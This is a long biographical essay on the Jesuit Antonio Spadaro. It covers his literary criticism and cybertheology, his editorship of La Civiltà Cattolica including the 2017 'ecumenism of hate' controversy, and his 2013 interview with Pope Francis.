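# Antonio Spadaro SJ: his career as Jesuit, editor and Vatican official

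## How did Spadaro become a Jesuit, a literary critic and a theologian of the internet?

Antonio Spadaro, born in Messina, Sicily, on 6 July 1966, is an Italian Jesuit priest, theologian and literary critic. From 2011 to 2023 he edited *La Civiltà Cattolica*, a Jesuit review based in Rome whose main articles need Vatican approval. Outside Italy people know him mostly for his long interview with Pope Francis in August 2013. Since 1 January 2024 he has been undersecretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a Vatican department where he ranks below the prefect and the secretary. Earlier, he was a schoolteacher who wrote about novelists and poets, and the way he read them greatly influenced his later writing about the internet.

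### Entry, ordination and vows

The Jesuits, formally the Society of Jesus, are a Catholic religious order that Ignatius of Loyola founded in the sixteenth century. Members take vows of poverty, chastity and obedience and go where their superiors send them, so a Jesuit only partly chooses his career. Training is slow and begins with two years as a novice. During this time a new member makes the Spiritual Exercises, Ignatius's programme of prayer, in which he imagines scenes from the Gospels and speaks with the figures in them. He then takes first vows and studies philosophy and theology, usually working for a few years in between, often in a school. Future priests are ordained near the end of their theology studies. Jesuits take final vows later, after a last period of prayer and study called the third probation. Those who make solemn profession also take a fourth vow, of obedience to the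 pope about missions.

Spadaro described his vocation in a July 2012 interview with Colin Steele, published by Georgetown University's Berkley Center as *A Conversation with Antonio Spadaro, SJ, Journalist at Civiltà Cattolica Review, Rome* (2012). He went to a Jesuit middle school, then to a secondary school of the Salesians, another religious order, and then to a secular university. As a student he read a pamphlet about the Jesuits and made a retreat based on the Exercises, where he felt such peace that he was fairly sure he would join the Jesuits once he had his degree. According to the curriculum vitae attached to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2023), he earned a philosophy degree from the University of Messina in 1988 and then entered the Jesuit novitiate. He was ordained on 21 December 1996 and took solemn vows on 24 May 2007.

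Some press reports of his Vatican appointment give different dates. Clerical Whispers' *Pope Francis appoints Father Spadaro to Vatican post* (2023), for example, dates his entry into the order to 1996 and his ordination to 2007. He was in fact ordained in 1996 and took his solemn vows in 2007. Someone who did not know that Jesuits take final vows long after ordination could easily make this mistake. Spadaro himself confirmed that he joined in 1988.

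He had expected to spend his life teaching in secondary schools, and he taught in them for a time. He also kept writing, and someone at *La Civiltà Cattolica* noticed and invited him to contribute an article, then others. In 1998 his superior asked whether he would like to move into the journal's community in Rome and write for it regularly. He agreed, and the journal admitted him to its College of Writers, the group of Jesuits who produce it. He told Steele that all this had happened by accident.

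The Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuit university in Rome, awarded him a doctorate in theology in 2000. His dissertation was almost certainly about the Italian novelist Pier Vittorio Tondelli. A library catalogue lists Spadaro's book *Lontano dentro se stessi* (2002), on the expectation of salvation in Tondelli, as the partial edition of a dissertation, though it does not name the university. The German library record *Spadaro, Antonio 1966-* in Index Theologicus also lists a doctorate in philosophy, but the Vatican's curriculum vitae lists only his first degree in that subject, from Messina. The discrepancy may have arisen because Italian graduates carry the title *dottore* after a first degree.

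He also taught at the Gregorian, where he was on the staff by 2006, according to the catalogue entry for Spadaro (2006), *La grazia della parola*, a study of poetry in the thought of the German Jesuit theologian Karl Rahner. He was still teaching there after he became editor in 2011, according to his publisher's biography, Herder's *Antonio Spadaro*. Neither source lists his courses, but the books he was writing in those years were mostly about literature.

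### What literature does for faith

Tondelli (1955–1991) was an unlikely subject for a Jesuit journal. Magistrates had seized his first book, *Altri libertini* (1980), as luridly blasphemous, and homosexuality is a theme in much of his fiction. The journal's first article on him was Spadaro's *La religiosità dell'attesa nell'opera di Pier Vittorio Tondelli* ("The religiosity of waiting in the work of Pier Vittorio Tondelli") (1995), published fourteen months before Spadaro was ordained.

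Spadaro looked for what he called seeds of religiosity in Tondelli's work and declined to pass a general verdict on him. He found the word "salvation" already in *Altri libertini*, a book of stories about drifting young people. His main text was Tondelli's last novel, *Camere separate* ("Separate Rooms", 1989), in which a man named Leo mourns his dead lover, Thomas. Leo cannot make sense of the Gospels, which strike him as scenes from a fable, but he loves the prophet Hosea, in whose book God speaks to Israel as an angry and wounded lover. Spadaro took separation to be the novel's real theme and compared it to Holy Saturday, the day between the Crucifixion and Easter, when Christ is dead and has not yet risen. On this reading, Leo's grief is more than a defeat, because separation leaves an emptiness that persists as desire, a condition Spadaro called waiting, and so points to whatever could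 fill it.

Spadaro concluded from this that Tondelli's pages contain a "theological grammar", a stock of words, verb forms and metaphors that believers can use. In his view, it comes from Tondelli's frankness and inventive language, not from any doctrinal intention. He argued more generally that literature gives faith a language for experiences such as abandonment and delay, which religious writing tends to tidy up.

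Spadaro set out his theory more fully in *Abitare nella possibilità* ("Dwelling in Possibility", 2008). His fellow Jesuit Castelli (2008) wrote in *La letteratura* that the first part of the book is about what literature is, and the second uses the Spiritual Exercises to trace what literary experience can be. The critic Luigi Preziosi (2021) explained the reasoning in *Ulteriori appunti in margine ad una teoria della letteratura*. For Spadaro, reading matters when it changes the reader, as a spiritual experience does. People have spiritual experiences in a particular form, with the tools that suit them, and for a Jesuit the obvious form is the Exercises. Someone making the Exercises enters the scene of a Gospel passage, looks around and answers back. Spadaro wanted people to read novels and poems in the same way, and he stressed that such reading is interactive as well as inward.

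The subtitle of Spadaro's essay *«Non tantum lecturi sed facturi»* expresses the idea by presenting the Exercises as a model for reading the poetic text as a "virtual space". According to the publisher's description of *La grazia della parola*, his book on Rahner, practice in listening to poetry is also a precondition for listening to the word of God. This is a stronger claim than the one about grammar. It treats literature as a kind of training for faith, whereas the Tondelli essay had treated it as a source of words.

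A Catholic critic who reads this way may find Christianity wherever he looks. Preziosi raised this concern about Tondelli and the novelist Cesare Pavese, a professed atheist, but concluded that Spadaro had no such intention. That seems right for Tondelli, who said in 1989 that he had a religiosity of his own, within Christianity. In hospital in October 1991, weeks before his death, Tondelli was making notes for a book about Masses he had attended, and he signed his last letter to a friend as a brother in Christ. Preziosi's conclusion is harder to accept for some of the writers in *L'altro fuoco* ("The Other Fire"), the follow-up in which Spadaro tried his method on authors as different as Pavese, Oscar Wilde and the Swedish novelist Stig Dagerman. One chapter concerns Giorgio Bassani's novel *L'airone* ("The Heron"), whose hero kills himself. Preziosi found no explicit religiosity in the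 novel, but Spadaro read the suicide as a craving for the absolute.

He also held that all literature is Christian, "by affirmation or by negation", because it is about human beings. No novel could count against that claim, so it is weak as a thesis about what Bassani meant. It works better as an account of what a believer can get from a book whose author believed nothing, and that may be all Spadaro needed. In his later book on Tondelli, Spadaro (2023), *Ho sempre cercato tutto*, he kept closer to the evidence. He adopted Tondelli's view that a critic should understand the horizon a text comes from, and he set out to reconstruct what the novelist had read.

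Spadaro also edited an Italian collection of essays, letters and reviews by the American Catholic novelist Flannery O'Connor. He had built his first website earlier in the 1990s when he founded BombaCarta in 1998, the year he moved to the journal. According to Herder's biography, it was one of the first Italian creative-writing sites. In 2012 he told Steele that a blog of his, presumably the same project, had been one of the first online hubs for creative writing in Italy and was still doing well. His book *La pagina che illumina* ("The Page That Illuminates") treats creative writing as a spiritual exercise.

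### Cybertheology

Spadaro told Steele that he arrived at cybertheology by combining his two greatest interests, Jesuit spirituality and the online world. Many people were writing about the internet's social effects, but he saw nobody writing about its spiritual ones. After his first article on the subject in *La Civiltà Cattolica*, the Italian bishops' conference asked him to address its assembly on the "digital Church", and bishops in other countries made similar requests. He started a blog, Cyberteologia, in 2011. His book came out in Italian in 2012, and Fordham University Press published it in English in 2014 as *Cybertheology: Thinking Christianity in the Era of the Internet*.

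Spadaro defines cybertheology as "reflection on the thinkability of the faith in the light of the Web's logic", as quoted by Barnaby Hughes in *Church Life Journal*'s review of *Cybertheology*. He reasons from the traditional formula for theology, *intellectus fidei*, or believers' attempt to understand their faith. They do this with the habits of thought they have, and the internet changes those habits, beginning with how people search for things, including God and meaning. So it will also change how they think about faith.

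It follows that the usual Catholic question about the internet, how to use it well, is too narrow. Spadaro still answered that question when Steele interviewed him, saying that the Net is neither good nor bad in itself and that each person has to decide what to look for there and how long to stay. But he wanted to move beyond moralising about a tool and ask how to live in the time of the Net, because he thought of it more as part of people's surroundings than as a tool they could put down.

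Authority changes in those surroundings. Spadaro gave the example of news, where readers once relied on a professional editor to judge whether a report was sound, but many now assemble their own sources, with no central power or mediator to judge them. He saw the same thing starting in religion, where people can find any text, theory or practice they like, and he thought this would inevitably change their relationship with liturgy and scripture. The premise that there was no mediator was already doubtful in 2012, when search engines and social networks were ranking what their users saw. Still, his question about who decides which sources to trust, and why, does not depend on that premise.

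Spadaro was more guarded in the book than in conversation. A review of *Cybertheology* in *America*, the American Jesuit magazine, called it mostly cautionary. In the book, Spadaro warned that "open source theology", a style of religious discussion modelled on collaborative software in which every conclusion is open to revision, might conflict with the Catholic understanding of authority and tradition. He also rejected the network as a model for the Church, because a network forms when like-minded people choose one another, whereas in Catholic teaching grace comes from outside and creates the community. Hughes thought him too hard on open source, since its communities have both authority and tradition. Linus Torvalds managed the development of the Linux operating system carefully, and programmers put strong social pressure on anyone tempted to split a project.

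The second change Spadaro described to Steele is the move towards participation, an idea almost unchanged from his literary theory. People online read or watch something, then comment on it and pass it on. A person making the Spiritual Exercises imagines entering the scripture story and talking with its characters, rather than pondering it in silence. Both go deeper by interacting, he said, and so the Exercises are in many ways perfectly suited to the spirituality of the internet age. The parallel is attractive but loose. Leaving a comment is also interactive, but it has little else in common with Ignatius's method, which takes weeks, usually with a director, and aims at a change of life.

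Interaction at a distance also complicates the idea of presence. Someone on a video call is present in a way that a letter-writer is not, and Spadaro asked Steele whether one could conceivably say a valid Mass by Skype, meaning one in which the sacrament really takes place. In the interview he left the question open, as an example of what theologians would soon face. In the book he answered no, arguing that virtual reality cannot replace the tangible experience of a Christian community and that the real presence on which the sacraments depend cannot pass through a screen.

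The Dominican Robert Verrill (2016), in his *New Blackfriars* review *Cybertheology*, agreed with Spadaro about the sacraments but objected to his project as a whole. Verrill distinguished two aims in Spadaro's cybertheology. The first is to reflect theologically on the Web, which is a form of contextual theology, or thinking about faith within a particular human setting. The second is to apply habits of thought formed by the Web to theology itself. Verrill accepted the first aim but doubted that the Web's way of thinking is any good for theology, and he found Spadaro's examples unconvincing. Spadaro had noticed that computing borrows religious words such as "save" and "convert", and suggested that converting an unreadable file, which restores a broken relationship with its contents, might help explain religious conversion. Verrill replied that he had been converting files for years and had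 never thought of it that way.

The other main example was Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit who held that human thought was forming a single layer around the earth, the noosphere, and converging on Christ at the end of history. Spadaro connected the internet with this process. Verrill answered that the connection can persuade only readers who already accept Teilhard.

Spadaro's book comes closest to a reply. In it he had already refused to treat cybertheology as one contextual theology among others, arguing that the Web is too much a part of ordinary life to be marked off as a special setting. That is a fair point about the Web, but it does not answer the objection. If the Web shapes everyone's thinking, it will also shape theologians' thinking, and may do so badly. Spadaro's firmest conclusions, on the sacraments, the Church and authority, all come from using Catholic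 doctrine to test the Web's logic, which is the half of the project Verrill accepted. Even the comparison with the Exercises uses a sixteenth-century method of prayer to explain what people do online, rather than the reverse.

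## What did Spadaro change at La Civiltà Cattolica, and why was he criticised?

Spadaro took over a journal that people read largely to find out what the Vatican is thinking. Carlo Maria Curci, a Jesuit, founded *La Civiltà Cattolica* in Naples in April 1850, with strong support from Pope Pius IX, to defend the papacy against liberal and Protestant critics. He moved it to Rome within the year because of censorship. In 1866 Pius formed the contributors into the College of Writers, which Spadaro would later join. Contributors wrote anonymously until 1933, and the whole college still takes responsibility for articles signed by one member.

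In the 1880s La Civiltà Cattolica ran articles falsely claiming that Jews killed Christian children for their blood, and in 1938 it commented favourably on the Fascist government's racial manifesto. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Villanova University, wrote in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal in 2017 that the journal's modern outlook began with Roberto Tucci, who became editor in the late 1950s. Tucci put the journal behind Pope John XXIII and the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965), where the world's Catholic bishops accepted religious freedom and sought better relations with other churches.

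### What Vatican approval means

Before publication, every article goes to the Secretariat of State, which handles general affairs and diplomacy for the Holy See, the Church's central government. Spadaro told America magazine in 2017 that officials there always read and approve the articles. Approval shows that a senior office saw a text and allowed its publication, but it does not make the text papal teaching or show that the pope read it and agreed. In Faggioli's view, the most disputed article of Spadaro's editorship was not the official position of the journal, the Jesuits or the Vatican.

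The journal's history supports him. It opposed the theory of evolution, and because the Vatican made no direct statements on the subject, people long relied on the journal for the Vatican's view. When the Vatican opened the archive of its doctrinal office in 1998, historians found that officials there had often been less dogmatic than the journal suggested.

Readers still have some reason to look for signals in the journal. George Weigel, a conservative American Catholic commentator, observed that the vetting gives its articles a "quasi-official" status. Catholic News Agency's *Civilta Cattolica inspired counterproductive debate, American critics say* reported that he asked whether anyone who knew American religion had vetted the 2017 article, and suggested that both the journal and the Secretariat might be better off without the arrangement. His question is fair, since outsiders cannot tell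 how closely the officials read.

### New languages and new writers

Before Spadaro became editor in October 2011, the journal came out only in Italian. In early 2017, around the time of its 4,000th issue, he launched English, French, Spanish and Korean editions. By the time he left in September 2023, it also had Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Portuguese editions, bringing the total to eight, according to De Carolis's Vatican News report, *Jesuit journal "La Civiltà Cattolica" announces new leadership*. Counts of nine appear to include the Italian original. In his farewell to readers, Spadaro thanked more than 200 Jesuits, on the staff and around the world, who had worked on the journal with him.

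Reference works give the journal's circulation as about 15,000 but don't date the figure, so it can't show whether the translations found new readers. The translations certainly changed who could object to an article. For example, an American bishop could now read one about his own country in English on the day it appeared.

Spadaro also brought the journal very close to Francis, through the 2013 interview and later through transcripts of the pope's talks with Jesuits. Faggioli thought that by 2017 the journal was a better guide to Francis than the Vatican's own departments. In June 2013 Pope Francis (2013) had asked its writers for dialogue, which he said means "being convinced that others have something good to say", and had told them to lower their guard.

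### The "ecumenism of hate"

The biggest row of Spadaro's editorship was about an article he wrote with Marcelo Figueroa, an Argentine Presbyterian pastor and old friend of Francis who edited the Argentine edition of the Vatican newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*. *Evangelical Fundamentalism and Catholic Integralism* (Spadaro and Figueroa, 2017), published on 13 July 2017, accused some American Catholics and evangelicals of building an "ecumenism of hate". Ecumenism normally means efforts to bring divided churches closer together.

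They began with political language, arguing that American politicians had fallen into Manichaeism, a habit, named after an ancient religion, of dividing the world into absolute good and absolute evil. Their examples were George W. Bush's "axis of evil" and Donald Trump's talk of the "bad" and the "very bad".

They then traced the theology behind the language to *The Fundamentals*, a set of volumes that the Californian millionaire Lyman Stewart published between 1910 and 1915 to resist modern ideas. In their account, groups inspired by such writers believe that God has blessed the United States, and they take Old Testament stories of conquest out of context. These groups also see climate disasters as confirming their belief, drawn from the Book of Revelation, that a final battle between God and Satan is coming. Spadaro and Figueroa also discussed Rousas John Rushdoony (1916–2001), a pastor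 who wanted the state to submit to the Bible. They wrote that his doctrine influences the thinking of Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist.

Spadaro and Figueroa wrote that Rushdoony's logic is no different from that of Islamic fundamentalism, and that jihadists and "new crusaders" drink from wells "not too far apart". They added that Islamic State also wants to bring on an apocalypse as soon as possible.

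After a passage on the prosperity gospel, the belief that God wants his followers to be rich and healthy, they turned to Catholics. They argued that "Catholic integralists" and evangelical fundamentalists find common ground on abortion, same-sex marriage and religious education, and share a "nostalgic dream of a theocratic type of state". They considered hostility to migrants and Muslims the most dangerous part of the alliance. Their Catholic example was Church Militant, an American website that had likened Trump to Constantine, the first Christian emperor of Rome, and Hillary Clinton to Diocletian, who persecuted Christians.

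Spadaro and Figueroa thought the alliance depended on fear. In their account, politicians exaggerate disorder, and religion is then presented as the guarantor of order. They contrasted this with Francis, who they said refuses to give religious backing to any political power or to treat anyone as a permanent enemy.

The article's theological history is its weakest part. On Bannon's beliefs, Spadaro and Figueroa cited *The Fourth Turning*, a book by William Strauss and Neil Howe about recurring cycles in American history. The book may well explain why Bannon expected a crisis, but it doesn't connect him with Rushdoony. They also grouped Rushdoony with fundamentalists who await Armageddon. Rushdoony expected Christians to win the world over gradually, before Christ's return, and many of those fundamentalists believe roughly the opposite.

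The jihadist comparison is narrower than many readers thought. *A Vatican Shot Across the Bow for Hard-Line U.S. Catholics*, a New York Times report from August 2017, applied it to the worldview of American evangelicals and hard-line Catholics. Spadaro and Figueroa had applied it to the doctrine of Rushdoony, where it has some merit because he wanted to put the state under scripture. But they never explained how many people held that doctrine, or how to tell them apart from someone who simply votes against abortion, so it was easy to read the comparison more broadly.

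### What the critics got right

Several critics complained that they could not tell whom the article was about. In First Things' *Spadaro Contra Franciscum*, P. J. Smith pointed out that Spadaro and Figueroa never define integralism. The omission matters because the word usually refers to the view that political authority should recognise the Catholic faith and defer to the Church where people's salvation is at stake, and few Catholics who vote on abortion hold that view. The editors of Commonweal, who had little sympathy for the Catholic right, objected that the article lumped together neoconservatives who had embraced the Second Vatican Council and traditionalists who had more or less rejected it. They also said it confused fundamentalists with evangelicals. The text supports this last charge, since Spadaro and Figueroa treated "evangelical fundamentalist" as more or less another name for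 the evangelical right.

In *Civilta Cattolica Misses Richness of Catholic-Evangelical Relations*, Drew Christiansen (2017), a Jesuit who had worked for the American bishops, described evangelicals whom the article had left out. He recalled working with the Evangelical Environmental Network, a coalition of some 700 congregations that campaigned for clean air and endangered species. He also wrote that American evangelicals had made possible Francis's meeting with Trump earlier that year. These examples don't refute a claim about fundamentalists, but they show how misleading the picture becomes when that label is applied to evangelicals in general.

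Stephen White questioned the Catholic half of the alliance in his *Catholic Herald* article *Antonio Spadaro has discovered a brand of Protestantism he doesn't like*. Church Militant was a real problem, White wrote, and the archbishop of Detroit had forbidden it to use the word "Catholic" in its name. But he thought it was so far out on the right-wing fringe that Spadaro and Figueroa had to be either overestimating its influence or using it as a stand-in for everything they disliked in American Catholicism. They called it a successful platform but gave no audience figures. They named no other Catholic organisation in the alliance, so their only evidence for a Catholic movement is one website. This is probably the most damaging objection.

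Chaput (2017), the archbishop of Philadelphia, cared more about motives. In *A Word About Useful Tools*, he wrote that Catholics and evangelicals had rarely cooperated when he was a young priest, and that shared principles and a real danger to religious liberty had since brought them together, not a wish for power. He accused Spadaro and Figueroa of dismissing that danger as a "narrative of fear". In fact they had called the erosion of religious liberty a grave threat, and they used "narrative of fear" later, when discussing public anxiety and Francis's response to it. But they had also warned against defending religious liberty in "fundamentalist terms" without naming anyone who did so, and an archbishop who had campaigned on the issue could reasonably suspect that they meant him. He had the better case on motives, because Spadaro and Figueroa offered almost no evidence that the people they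 described wanted a theocracy.

Smith also argued that the article contradicted Francis. Spadaro and Figueroa had written that the pope wants to break the "organic link between culture, politics, institution and Church". Smith replied that Francis constantly stresses how everything is connected, and concluded that Spadaro and Figueroa wanted believers to leave their faith behind when they enter politics. That conclusion goes too far, because they wrote of a Christian politics that directs history towards justice and peace, and quoted Francis on Christianity's duty to serve Europe. Faggioli's reading fits better. He thought they were defending a distinction between religious and political authority, an old Catholic idea that is less strict than the American separation of church and state. Even so, the "organic link" sentence is careless, and they gave no source for it.

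Faggioli also defended the article as a rare view of American Christianity from abroad. He saw among American Catholics a growing nostalgia for a time when the Church stood legally above the state. He found it ironic that American Catholics, who had once defended liberal democracy against *La Civiltà Cattolica*, had now changed places with it. He defended the article's concern more convincingly than its evidence. He credited Spadaro and Figueroa with mentioning Charles Colson, an evangelical leader in the real alliance with conservative Catholics, but Colson does not appear in their English text.

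Spadaro answered the critics in the *America* interview, the day after publication. He said that he and Figueroa were writing about "fringe groups" of Catholic integralists and some groups of evangelical fundamentalists, and had not meant to demonise anyone. He approved of Catholics and evangelicals working together for the poor, for migrants and for the protection of human life. This is a much more defensible position than the one in the article, where the word "fringe" never appears and the alliance is about winning mass electoral support. If he and Figueroa had written that in the article, Chaput and Christiansen would have had much less to object to. Figueroa was less conciliatory. According to *I'm right; you're wrong* (Lawler, 2017), he tweeted that Chaput's criticism confirmed they had written the right thing. That is hard to reconcile with what Francis had asked of the journal in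 2013.

Raymond de Souza (2017), a Canadian priest and columnist, thought the journal would never have printed the piece if its editor had not written it (*Article by pope's confidantes adds little to understanding Trump's America*). He could not prove this, but Spadaro, the person best placed to send the article back for more evidence, had co-written it. Francis does not seem to have minded. The New York Times found no sign of a reprimand, and Spadaro promoted the article almost daily for weeks. In 2019, speaking to Jesuits in Mozambique, the pope recommended that they read Spadaro and Figueroa, as La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana reported. The published conversation shows that he meant two articles, including the one on the "ecumenism of hate".

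### Two plus two

Spadaro had already annoyed many of the same critics with a tweet on 5 January that year. He wrote that theology is not mathematics and that "2 + 2 in #Theology can make 5", because it has to do with God and people's real lives (Catholic World Report, 2017). Catholics were then arguing about *Amoris Laetitia*, Francis's 2016 document on the family, and especially about whether some divorced and remarried people could receive communion.

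Critics took him to mean that theology may contradict itself. The philosopher Francis Beckwith replied that incoherent reasoning is a fault in theology too. Spadaro responded the next day by quoting Benedict XVI, the previous pope, who had said that God is love as well as mathematical reason. The quotation does little to support him, because Benedict was saying that reason and love belong together in God, and he had argued elsewhere that God never acts against reason.

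In First Things' *Theology isn’t Math; but it is Theology*, Weigel suggested a kinder reading, that a priest helping people in complicated situations is not a teacher drilling children in addition. Spadaro very likely meant something like this. Carlo Lancellotti, a mathematician writing in First Things, also thought the real target was "rigid thought". But the slogan makes the point poorly. A priest who looks closely at a marriage learns more facts about it, and those facts may change his answer without changing the arithmetic. On 15 January Spadaro tweeted again, with a picture of some algebra, and Lancellotti found the mistake in it, a square root with the wrong sign.

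### The Canaanite woman

The last dispute of his editorship began outside the journal on 20 August 2023, when the Italian daily *Il Fatto Quotidiano* published his commentary on that Sunday's Gospel. In the passage, a Canaanite woman, a pagan, begs Jesus to heal her daughter. He ignores her at first, then says that he came only for Israel and that it is wrong to throw the children's bread to the dogs. She answers that even dogs eat the crumbs from their masters' table. Jesus praises her faith and heals the girl.

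Pentin translated the whole text in *Papal Adviser Father Antonio Spadaro Accused of ‘Heretical Blasphemy’*. Spadaro called Jesus's replies callous and mocking, and wrote that he appears "as if he were blinded by nationalism and theological rigour". In Spadaro's reading, the woman's answer upsets Jesus's rigidity and "converts" him, and by the end Jesus too "appears healed" and free of the rigid assumptions of his time. Spadaro called this the seed of a revolution.

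The Church teaches that Jesus was God and man and never sinned. Scandroglio (2023), in *Gesù “rigido” e peccatore, l’eresia di padre Spadaro*, argued that a Jesus who needs healing from rigidity must have been a sinner, so the commentary was heresy. He wrote that the Church has always explained Jesus's harsh words as a way of teaching, since God sometimes delays granting what people ask for so that their faith can grow.

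Spadaro never wrote that Jesus sinned; Scandroglio inferred it from his column. At the most provocative moments Spadaro wrote that Jesus "appears" blinded or healed, and he put "convert" in quotation marks. He seems to have been reading the Gospel as he read novels, from inside the scene, where a bystander would see only a man being cruel to a desperate mother. But he also wrote, without "appears", of *una caduta di tono, di stile, di umanità*, a lapse of tone, style and humanity. A reader could fairly take that as a judgement on Jesus, and Spadaro did nothing in the short newspaper column to rule it out. In his *Angelus* address the same day, Francis (2023) made a similar point about the same passage more safely, describing God as firm but not rigid, and able to change his plans out of love.

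Johan Verschueren, the Jesuit official responsible for the order's houses in Rome, told Pentin that he had received no request to sanction Spadaro or open a doctrinal inquiry. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who headed the Pontifical Academy of Theology, publicly opposed Scandroglio's article, as Cascioli reported in the newspaper that had published it.

### Leaving the journal

On 14 September 2023, less than four weeks after the commentary, Spadaro announced that he was leaving. He said the decision came from his Jesuit superiors and had been "agreed upon one year ago", according to Catholic News Agency (2023). If so, the August dispute cannot have caused his departure. Francis named him to the Vatican's culture department the same day. When Cannavò (2023), interviewing him for *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, mentioned gossip that the new post was a demotion, Spadaro laughed. He had been editor for twelve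 years, as long as Bartolomeo Sorge, a predecessor he admired.

Arturo Sosa, the head of the Jesuits, appointed the Portuguese Jesuit Nuno da Silva Gonçalves to take over on 1 October. In his farewell in issue 4,158, Spadaro wrote that he was handing on the job with gratitude, a touch of nostalgia and "a certain amount of relief".

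## How was the 2013 interview with Pope Francis made, and what followed from it?

Spadaro had edited *La Civiltà Cattolica* for about seventeen months when the cardinals elected Jorge Mario Bergoglio, the archbishop of Buenos Aires, in March 2013. Bergoglio took the name Francis and became the first Jesuit pope. He was wary of interviews and had avoided them in Argentina because he thought journalists might get him into trouble, but that August he spent about six hours answering Spadaro's questions.

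### How the editors got the interview

At *America*, the idea of interviewing the pope came from James Martin, the magazine's editor at large, who suggested it to the editor, Matt Malone, a few weeks after the election (Malone 2013). The pope's spokesman, Federico Lombardi, told them that Francis generally disliked interviews, and suggested they put their questions to Francis at a press conference. Malone then learned that *La Civiltà Cattolica* also wanted an interview. It seemed the ideal partner because it was close to the pope and the Vatican already approved its contents. Spadaro approached Lombardi for both journals, and Francis agreed.

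Spadaro's own account begins later, at a meeting of Jesuit editors in Lisbon where, he wrote, the proposal for a joint interview emerged. This is compatible with Malone's account, in which Francis had already consented and the editors in Lisbon decided to bring in journals in other languages. According to Malone, they also agreed that each journal would send questions to Spadaro, who would combine them and put them to the pope in person.

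Spadaro began the interview on 19 August at Casa Santa Marta, the Vatican guesthouse where Francis had chosen to live. They met twice more that month, for two hours each time, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Spadaro transcribed the Italian recording, edited it for clarity and length, and went through the text with Francis, who approved it. *America* then commissioned five people to translate it into English. The translators, listed in Perlego's e-book edition, *A Big Heart Open to God*, included Massimo Faggioli, who later defended Spadaro's 2017 article on American Christians. Jesuit journals in 16 countries published the interview on 19 September. Martin had worried beforehand that it might be "kind of a dud", he said in Patheos' *Fr. James Martin on The Big Interview*.

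### Reading it as a record

Because Francis approved the text of Spadaro's interview, readers can be confident that he was willing to stand by the words in quotation marks, though they can't tell what he added, softened or took out when he and Spadaro reviewed it. Readers can't have the same confidence in his next famous interview, with the Italian newspaper editor Eugenio Scalfari. As a Commonweal contributor noted, Scalfari made no recording and reconstructed the conversation afterwards.

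The English version of the interview has about 12,000 words, which would take roughly 80 minutes to read aloud, so most of the six hours of conversation is missing. Spadaro wrote that Francis often broke off to add to an earlier answer, but the printed answers follow a clear order under headings. The narration opens on 19 August and continues as if the two men had talked in a single sitting. Spadaro must therefore have arranged at least some of the sequence himself.

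Spadaro's narration needs more caution than the quotations. In the full text, Thinking Faith's *A Big Heart Open to God* (2013), he writes that Francis began to realise over lunch on 13 March that the cardinals might elect him, and felt a deep peace together with "a great darkness". Spadaro says he had not yet switched on his recorder when Francis told him this, so the account depends on his memory and on Francis's approval. The same British Jesuit journal also published a shorter web version, Spadaro's *A Big Heart Open to God* (2013), which includes the story but not the detail about the recorder.

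Elsewhere in the piece, Spadaro interprets the pope's words. When Francis praised Peter Faber, one of the first Jesuits, for his gentleness and his willingness to talk to opponents, Spadaro added that a French scholar had called Faber "the reformed priest", and concluded that this kind of reform inspired the pope. He may well be right, but a reader could easily mistake his conclusion for the pope's own statement. The Holy See's website carries the whole piece, including the narration, as Spadaro's *Interview with Pope Francis* (2013).

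Spadaro's was Francis's first long interview for print, though people often call it his first interview, as Santa Clara University's *Citation* for Spadaro's honorary doctorate does. America reported in 2014 that Israel's Channel 2 had interviewed Francis at Santa Marta itself on 13 June 2013. On 28 July he had also taken reporters' questions at length on the flight home from Rio de Janeiro (Vatican's *Press Conference of Pope Francis During the Return Flight* (2013)). That evening the Brazilian network TV Globo broadcast an interview that he had recorded in Rio, according to Congresso em Foco.

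### What Francis said, and what Spadaro asked

Several journals contributed questions, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote most of them, but Spadaro plainly improvised some. He dropped the first question he had prepared and instead asked, "Who is Jorge Mario Bergoglio?" After a silence Francis answered, "I am a sinner", and insisted that this was not a figure of speech. He soon expanded it to "a sinner whom the Lord has looked upon". He said he felt like Matthew, the tax collector in Caravaggio's painting, who holds on to his money when Jesus calls him, as if to say that Jesus must mean someone else. Francis said he had accepted his election as a sinner who trusted in God's mercy. People usually quote only the short version of his answer, which omits his point that God had chosen him despite his unworthiness.

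Spadaro asked Francis what it meant for a Jesuit to be pope. Francis answered "discernment", the Jesuit practice of reaching a decision through prayer, attention to circumstances and time. He applied it to reforming the Church, saying that many people expect quick changes but lasting ones need foundations. He added that he distrusts the first decision that comes into his head because it is usually wrong.

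Spadaro then asked Francis about his experience of government, and the answer showed where this distrust came from. Francis had become head of the Jesuits in Argentina at 36, which he called "crazy". He made decisions abruptly and alone, and people accused him of being an ultraconservative. He told Spadaro that he had never been a right-winger and that his authoritarian manner had caused the trouble. As pope he wanted real consultation, including with a group of eight cardinals from outside the Vatican's departments. He offered little in the way of a programme, and said that structural reforms come after a change of attitude among the clergy.

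That remark comes from the interview's most famous passage. Spadaro asked what the Church needed most and what kind of Church Francis dreamed of. Francis said he saw it "as a field hospital after battle", where it is useless to ask a badly injured person about cholesterol. The wounds must be treated first, he said, and the rest can be discussed afterwards. He also criticised both strict and lax confessors. The strict confessor leaves everything to the commandment and the lax one says there was no sin, and in his view neither takes responsibility for the person in front of him.

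Spadaro then asked about divorced and remarried Catholics and same-sex couples. Francis recalled letters from gay people in Buenos Aires who felt that the Church had always condemned them. He repeated what he had said on the flight from Rio, that he was no one to judge a gay person of good will who was searching for God. He added that he was only repeating the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. He then imagined a woman who has had a failed marriage and an abortion, is now happily remarried with five children, and sincerely regrets the abortion, and he asked what her confessor should do.

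It was only at this point that Francis said the Church cannot insist solely on abortion, gay marriage and contraception. Francis, not Spadaro, had brought up abortion and contraception, while thinking about a penitent. He said that people had reprimanded him for speaking little about such issues, that the Church's teaching on them was clear, and that he was "a son of the church". But he argued that the Church's teachings are not all equally important, and that preachers should begin with the news that Christ saves, go on to instruction, and draw moral conclusions last. He presented this new balance as a way of saving even the Church's moral teaching, which could otherwise fall "like a house of cards".

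Francis was vaguer about women. Spadaro reminded him of his remark on the Rio flight in July that the Church still lacked a profound theology of women, and asked what could make their role more visible. In the August interview, Francis mostly repeated the need for such a theology. He wanted women to have a stronger presence, including in places where the Church exercises authority, and said that Mary is more important than the bishops. He also warned against "female machismo". He proposed no new office and did not mention ordination.

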